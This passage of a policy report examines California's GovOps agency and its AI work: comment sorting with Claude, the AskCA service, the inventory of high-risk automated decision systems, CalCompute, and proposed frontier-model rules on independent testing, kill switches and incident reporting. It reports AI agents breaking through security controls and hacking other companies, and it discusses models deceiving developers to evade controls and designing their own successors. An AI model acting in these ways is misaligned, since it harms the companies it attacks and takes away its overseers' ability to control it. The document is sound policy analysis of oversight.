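The next project, in fall 2025, drew 2,477 comments from 1,469 state employees on making government more efficient. The Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) wanted AI to extract each proposed solution so that staff could count the most popular ones. This failed because the comments were too long and varied to match. Researchers instead sorted a sample into themes by hand and had AI apply those themes to the rest. When the model couldn't place a comment, it sometimes assigned all 65 subthemes to it. Staff rewrote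 the prompt and labeled the remaining hard cases themselves, according to ODI's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees*. This candid account is more useful than most of the state's announcements because another agency could learn from the mistakes.

From May 7 to July 2, 2026, any Californian could answer questions about AI and work, and small discussion groups followed. Newsom's workforce order of May 21 told state agencies to prepare for job disruption caused by AI and to use Engaged California's findings "to the extent practicable". The resulting report came out on October 13. The ideas with the strongest support were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The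 human checks are more important if ODI again used Claude to sort the comments, because an AI company's product would then have helped summarize what people think of AI companies.

AskCA, announced on September 9, 2026, answers questions about state and local services. ODI built its knowledge base with Claude. Residents can start from an event, such as losing a home in a fire or opening a business, without knowing which department is responsible. ODI tested the prototype with more than 140 fire recovery leaders and survivors, a dozen job seekers and more than 100 general users, then invited adult residents to join the next round of testing, according to the Governor of California's *Government, made easier. Governor Newsom introduces AskCA* (2026).

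Groups of that size can show where people get stuck but are too small to measure how often AskCA gives a wrong answer to a rare, important question, such as one about a deadline for disaster aid. U.S. Digital Response, a volunteer technology group, designed tests of whether answers are accurate and come from government sources, and Stanford's RegLab is helping to measure performance. Neither organization gave an accuracy rate in its statements at the launch.

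### What counts as high-risk

AB 302, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2023, requires CDT to list every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop or buy, or propose to use, develop or buy. CDT must report to the Legislature by January 1 each year, starting in 2025. The law doesn't cover the courts or the University of California.

To count as high-risk, a system must produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human discretion in a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people. The law gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples. A system can therefore be high-risk even if an employee always makes the final decision.

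AB 302 covers statistical modeling and data analytics as well as AI, so an agency can't leave out an old scoring formula just because it falls outside the state's definition of AI. AB 2885, a 2024 law, put that single definition into several California statutes. It defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

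### From zero systems to six

The first inventory, in 2025, listed no high-risk systems, which CalMatters questioned at the time. Johnson later wrote in the CalMatters article *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the corrections department had already reported using software to predict behavior after release, and that the employment department had used a fraud detection system that interrupted benefits.

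The second report, released in June 2026, lists six systems in use, one in development and one discontinued trial. The table summarizes what the agencies told the California Department of Technology, as set out in its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*.

| System | Agency and status | What it does | Reported safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections; in use | Scores needs such as substance abuse treatment and helps staff plan rehabilitation | Outside validation studies; staff can override the result |
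| California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA) | Corrections; in use | Predicts felony arrest within three years of release | Revalidation by UC Irvine |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections; in use | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | Agents can override it but must give reasons |
| Proctorio | California State University; in use | Flags possible cheating in online exams, using data such as gaze and sound | Instructor training; appeals |
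| Turnitin AI detector | California State University; in use | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | Human review before discipline; appeals |
| Thomson Reuters UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development Department; in use | Ranks unemployment claims by fraud risk | Human review; appeal to a judge |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Cannabis Control; in development | Uses an OpenAI model to check whether packaging might attract children | Comparison with inspectors on hundreds of images; review on request |
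| Customized GPT | California State University; discontinued in October 2025 | Helped identify job applicants who met minimum qualifications | Human review |

The two generative tools on the list are the only ones not in use, so the state's purchasing rules for generative AI probably would not have covered any of the six systems that affect people now.

CDT surveyed 182 agencies for the second inventory. It received 175 responses and excused the other seven, mostly because another agency's response covered them or they were defunct or exempt. It then checked the flagged systems against the law's definition and met with the agencies that had reported them. Agencies could withdraw an entry or add one after the deadline.

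According to Johnson, CDT attributed the higher count to its more thorough evaluation of the responses, including these meetings. That can explain only part of the increase because, by CDT's account, it interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system. Those interviews could confirm or remove an entry, but they were unlikely to uncover a system at one of the roughly 165 agencies that reported none. Agencies still classify their own systems, so CDT may never interview a department that misreads the definition.

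CDT notes that the six areas named in the law don't include others, such as tax. A tax agency could easily misread this and conclude that it had nothing to report. But CDT told its reviewers that the list was not exhaustive, and it accepted unemployment insurance and cannabis regulation, which aren't among the six either.

### Unemployment claims and prison scores

The unemployment system fits the definition well. It sorts claims into high, medium and low risk, and staff use the result when deciding whether to ask a claimant for more information. Waiting weeks for benefits after losing a job is a significant effect, even if the department eventually pays in full. Human review doesn't exempt the system, because the law covers systems that assist a decision.

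Johnson, citing the Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that a fraud detection system paused benefits for 600,000 Californians between Christmas and New Year's in 2020. CalMatters' earlier article on purchasing rules described more than 600,000 denied claims. The difference matters because paused benefits may still be paid. The inventory gives no start date for the Thomson Reuters system and doesn't mention the 2020 episode, so readers can't use it to judge whether the software has improved since then.

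COMPAS is well known in other states for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and Johnson describes California's version as a recidivism score too. The corrections department calls it a needs assessment. Staff conduct a 74-question interview, and a high score for substance abuse, for example, triggers a referral to treatment. Even this use meets the definition, because the score helps decide who gets into a program. The department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, so it belonged in the first inventory.

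The California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA), the state's main tool for predicting reoffending, gives each person a score from 1 to 5 based on age, gender and criminal record. A score of 5 bars someone from the state's community reentry programs and places them under the strictest parole supervision. The score also feeds into the system that recommends responses to parole violations.

The department presents the CSRA as a "second opinion" on COMPAS, but by its own description the two mostly measure different things. A person can need a lot of help while posing little risk, so disagreement between the scores would not show that either is wrong.

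### How strong the safeguards are

The inventory gives no error rate for any of the eight systems. Cannabis Control reports that its tool's results were "very comparable" to inspectors' decisions but gives no percentage. California State University acknowledges studies showing that AI detectors can wrongly flag students, especially those who aren't native English speakers, but it lists no accuracy measure for Turnitin or Proctorio. The university's main protection is that a person reviews every flagged assignment before any punishment, which helps only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software.

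The right to appeal is weakest for the CSRA. The corrections department can't change an automated score, so a person must ask the county that reported their criminal history to correct it. That could fix a wrongly recorded conviction, but it doesn't help someone with an accurate record who thinks the formula is unfair to them.

Six agencies withdrew seven systems, and CDT agreed with all the withdrawals. Some withdrawals are easy to accept, such as those of a cybersecurity monitor and a video system at the California Science Center whose automated features were off. Caltrans withdrew its traffic and road safety tools because they inform research and make no judgments about individuals. The Department of Finance's reason for withdrawing its bill analysis tool does little more than repeat the legal definition. The Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called Case Services Data Analytics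 and Modeling, saying that it only compiles data and that the law excludes such systems. That may be right, but the name suggests that the system also analyzes and models data, and the explanation doesn't describe what it produces.

Johnson also noted that the inventory leaves out Poppy, the governor's generative AI pilots and California State University's ChatGPT contract. Leaving out a general writing assistant is probably correct under AB 302. But if an employee asks the assistant to summarize a policy and then denies an application based on the summary, the assistant's effect on the decision is harder to trace. CalHR planned to launch a tool on September 30, 2026, that uses AskCA's technology to match people's skills with state jobs. This tool is harder to classify because it concerns employment but suggests jobs to applicants rather than choosing among them.

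AB 302 only requires agencies to report these systems. Another bill, SB 1248, would have barred state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision, but it died in the Legislature's appropriations process in May 2026.

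## CalCompute and the agency's new role in AI safety

GovOps's first AI duties concerned software that the state uses, but since 2025 new laws have extended its work to the AI industry. Legislators told it to plan CalCompute, a publicly owned computing cluster, and later to certify outside organizations that assess AI models for safety risks. In November 2026, GovOps proposed much stricter rules for the companies that build the most powerful models.

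### Why build a public cluster

AI research needs specialized chips, which most researchers have to rent. At $3 an hour per chip, a university lab using 64 chips for a month would owe about $138,000. Many academic grants can't cover that, though a company can treat it as a routine expense.

Supporters of CalCompute want the state to own some computing hardware. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) describes CalCompute as a public option for cloud computing that would broaden access to AI development. The Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body, also called for a state-run computing center to serve agencies, universities and startups, according to BABL AI's *California's Little Hoover Commission Recommends Transformative AI Strategies for State Government*.

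A public cluster could also help with safety testing. Researchers could retrain a model that anyone can download to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, without asking a company for computing time. The cluster would help less with models that companies keep on their own servers, because testers need the developer's permission to examine those.

CalCompute would be unlikely to compete with the leading AI companies. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations in training. A cluster of 1,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2022, would need about eight years to perform that many operations at 40% of its theoretical speed.

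The obvious objection to CalCompute is its price. New York's Empire AI, a cluster shared by that state's universities, started in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private money. Chips also age quickly, so California would have to keep buying new ones or let researchers fall behind again. California already has commercial data centers, university clusters and national laboratories with supercomputers, so it could instead give researchers vouchers for existing services. Vouchers would cost less at the start and leave the risk of obsolescence with the suppliers. But they would keep researchers dependent on commercial prices, and the CalCompute law calls for a platform that is "fully owned and hosted".

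### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute first appeared in SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill on the safety of powerful AI models. The bill placed a planning consortium within GovOps and set a deadline of January 1, 2026, for its report. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, the day he signed SB 896. In his veto message, which the California Assembly (2025) quotes, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of AI policy experts, who published their final report in June 2025. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

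The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the CalCompute plan but extended its deadline by one year and dropped the compulsory audits. It relies mainly on disclosure. A frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify Cal OES of critical safety incidents. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for violations.

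SB 53 requires large developers to say how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any for a particular model. GovOps's departments play only a small role in this system. CDT recommends updates to the law each year (Governor of California, 2025).

### The consortium on paper

In Government Code section 11546.8, the California Legislature gave the CalCompute consortium 14 unpaid members:

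| Seats | Members | Appointed by |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Representatives of the University of California, other research institutions and national laboratories | Secretary of GovOps |
| 4 | Experts in technology and AI | Secretary of GovOps |
| 3 | Representatives of labor organizations for affected workers | Speaker of the Assembly |
| 3 | Representatives of other groups, such as ethicists and consumer advocates | Senate Rules Committee |

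The GovOps secretary fills a majority of the seats. None are reserved for AI companies, although the secretary could appoint people from industry as technical experts.

GovOps must send the consortium's report to the Legislature by January 1, 2027, and the consortium then dissolves. The report must cover:

- the public, private and nonprofit cloud computing that California already has
- the cost of building and maintaining CalCompute, and possible sources of money
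- who should govern and operate it
- who may use it, and how to choose among projects
- the state's technology workforce, and fair ways into it
- any proposed partnerships or contracts with companies and other nongovernmental bodies
- ways to give priority to current public employees in building and running it

The first two items could settle much of the argument about cost and overlap. The consortium has less freedom on ownership, because the statute requires CalCompute to include a state-owned platform and the staff to operate it and train users. The consortium must also make "reasonable efforts" to place CalCompute within the University of California. The university has researchers and experience with large computers, and the law would let it accept private donations for the project. It would also be a major user of the cluster, so other institutions would have reason to care how it divided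 computing time.

### No money, and a separate consortium

None of these duties takes effect until the Legislature appropriates money for them. SB 1047 had a similar condition but required the money to come through a budget act, whereas SB 53 also allows "other measure[s]".

The 2026 state budget left out CalCompute, and without an appropriation GovOps has no legal duty to produce the CalCompute report. The State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code* still lists the report as due on January 1, 2027, and shows no filing.

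An independent group led by Daniel Romo has formed a consortium to work on CalCompute. Romo says it has GovOps's approval, but his account doesn't make clear what the agency approved. GovOps's approval couldn't turn the group into the statutory consortium, which needs an appropriation and six members chosen by legislative leaders. The group can develop ideas and look for partners, but a plan it wrote would not be the report that SB 53 requires.

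### Certifying evaluators and registering auditors

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for certifying independent verification organizations with the expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend fixes. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. Auditors on the registry assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

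A company that sells a hiring tool built on a frontier model might need both kinds of review. An auditor could check whether the tool meets California's legal requirements, and a verification organization could test whether the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon. The tool could pass the audit even if the model failed the safety test.

The California Assembly analyzed an earlier version of SB 813 that would have created an AI standards and safety commission within the Business and Consumer Services Agency rather than GovOps. The commission would have written one set of standards for legal compliance and a more demanding set for safety.

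Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, issued on September 18, 2026, set deadlines for the new duties. By May 1, 2027, GovOps must publish the application requirements, procedures and criteria for verification organizations. By December 1, 2027, it must complete its first set of duties for the auditor registry and begin the next.

The May deadline covers only the application process, so GovOps may not have certified anyone by then. The criteria will also be harder to write than purchasing rules. GovOps has to decide, for example, how much money an evaluator may receive from a company it tests, and how to judge its technical skill when the tests change every few months. GovOps's departments are also customers of the industry, including Anthropic, whose models they buy at a discount. This is a reason for the agency to publish how it reaches its decisions, though it doesn't mean the agency will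 be lenient.

### The four questions in the September order

Newsom signed the order after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke through security controls and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He also cited apparent attempts by individuals to use AI to create biological weapons. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

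GovOps had until November 16 to advise him, in consultation with Cal OES and national experts, on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

- placing verification organizations inside large developers' labs for periodic audits
- having those organizations verify companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
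- adding more loss-of-control incidents to those that companies must report

The order itself did not require any company to install a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) pointed out.

The last question addressed a gap in SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harm generally counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent escaped a test and stole another company's data without hurting anyone, its developer might not have to report it. An incident in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls can count even without such harm, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk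 and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

Newsom's office announced four advisers on September 23, less than eight weeks before the deadline (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). Alondra Nelson had led the White House science office under Biden, and Rob Reich of Stanford had advised the federal AI Safety Institute. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins studies AI alignment and new legal systems for governing AI. Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive, was the first White House chief digital officer.

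### What GovOps recommended

Newsom released GovOps's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on November 18. The table compares SB 53 with the main proposals. It draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The information on company size comes from a statement by the auditing nonprofit AVERI in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026).

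| Subject | SB 53 | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards, with reference to national and international ones |
| Outside testing | Developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Independent testing is mandatory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Due within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Critical incidents are due within 48 hours, and more kinds of incident count |
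| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers show that they can shut models down, and the state can order it in an emergency |
| AI that develops AI | Large developers send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use | Developers disclose the computing power used to automate AI development, and the state can limit the practice |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain employees | Protection also for contractors and former employees |
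| Who counts as large | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Heavy spending on AI research is enough, regardless of revenue |

The change in who sets the standards may matter most. Under SB 53, a company with a vague framework can comply more easily than one that makes demanding promises. A common minimum would remove that advantage and give outside evaluators something to measure against. In his order, Newsom had suggested letting verification organizations decide which standards were adequate. GovOps instead gave that decision to the state, so that evaluators would not choose the standards they apply.

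Testing models throughout their lives is a response to the recent incidents, several of which began in companies' own testing environments. An evaluator who first sees a model shortly before its release can't prevent harm it causes during development. But evaluators who work inside a lab for months will see trade secrets and get to know the staff, so the state would need rules on confidentiality and perhaps on how long evaluators can stay.

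Newsom's order had asked about a shutdown switch that developers would build and outsiders would check. GovOps also proposed giving the state authority to order a shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system.

*Newsom signed an executive order to look into possible AI regulations* (Kay, 2026) reported doubts about whether a kill switch was technically feasible. Feasibility depends on where the model is. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off access and stop the computers. If thieves have copied the model or the developer has released it for download, ordering the developer to shut it down won't stop the other copies. A shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or emergency services relied on the model, so officials would have to decide quickly which danger was greater. A CalMatters commentary in Santa Monica Daily Press' *California Takes Action on AI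 Safety with Kill Switch* (2026) argued that the state would need more than a kill switch in any case.

The most far-reaching proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. GovOps is concerned that people could stop understanding how new models work and then lose control of their development. If companies disclosed their computing power, the state would have an early sign of how much of the work they had automated. A cap would be harder to write. A company could avoid a law that covered only development "without human input" by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of what the model was doing.

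Finally, GovOps suggested financing CalCompute with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would spare the general budget and make the industry pay for public research, but it could raise little money. If companies spent $100 million a year on audits, a 10% surcharge would raise $10 million, far less than the startup cost of New York's cluster. The money would also arrive slowly, because the state would first have to require the audits and approve auditors.

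### Supporters and doubts

Newsom's office published a page of favorable reactions the next day. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had expected the kill switch section to be "kind of silly" but found useful advice on how emergency powers should work. He described the report as banning recursive self-improvement, although the governor's summary refers only to authority to cap it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, called the report a detailed roadmap and predicted disputes over cost, timing and the powers of the states.

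Anthropic would be subject to the rules. Its chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the attention to independent evaluation. He supported the general direction but did not commit the company to accepting state shutdown orders or limits on its research.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, had reached similar conclusions about what SB 53 lacked a week before the report came out. It called for stronger outside evaluation, better information on serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, but warned that acting too early can lock in ineffective policies. GovOps's baseline standards would carry that risk if the state couldn't revise them as quickly as the technology changed.

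Evaluators' independence is a more immediate problem. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them. GovOps proposed that the state license verification organizations and revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise. It also suggested that the state consider assigning evaluators to companies. Assignment would address the pressure Saurous described more directly than licensing, because evaluators would no longer risk losing a client by reporting bad news. Bullock noted that the report leaves the Legislature to decide who selects and pays the evaluators.

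The shortage of experts makes this harder. The Carnegie study had 13 authors, one of whom has since moved to Anthropic and another to Cal OES, and one of its advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a small field and don't show bias, but they suggest that strict rules against past ties to AI companies could exclude many qualified testers, while loose rules would weaken the claim that the testing is independent.

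Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report "a starting point" and promised to move quickly with the Legislature in January to write standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. He said AI companies "do not get to grade their own safety". Becerra also supported funding for CalCompute during his campaign. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, 2026, but AVERI urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing powers. Even if a bill passed early in 2027, mandatory testing by certified organizations would have to wait for GovOps, which has until May to publish its application criteria.
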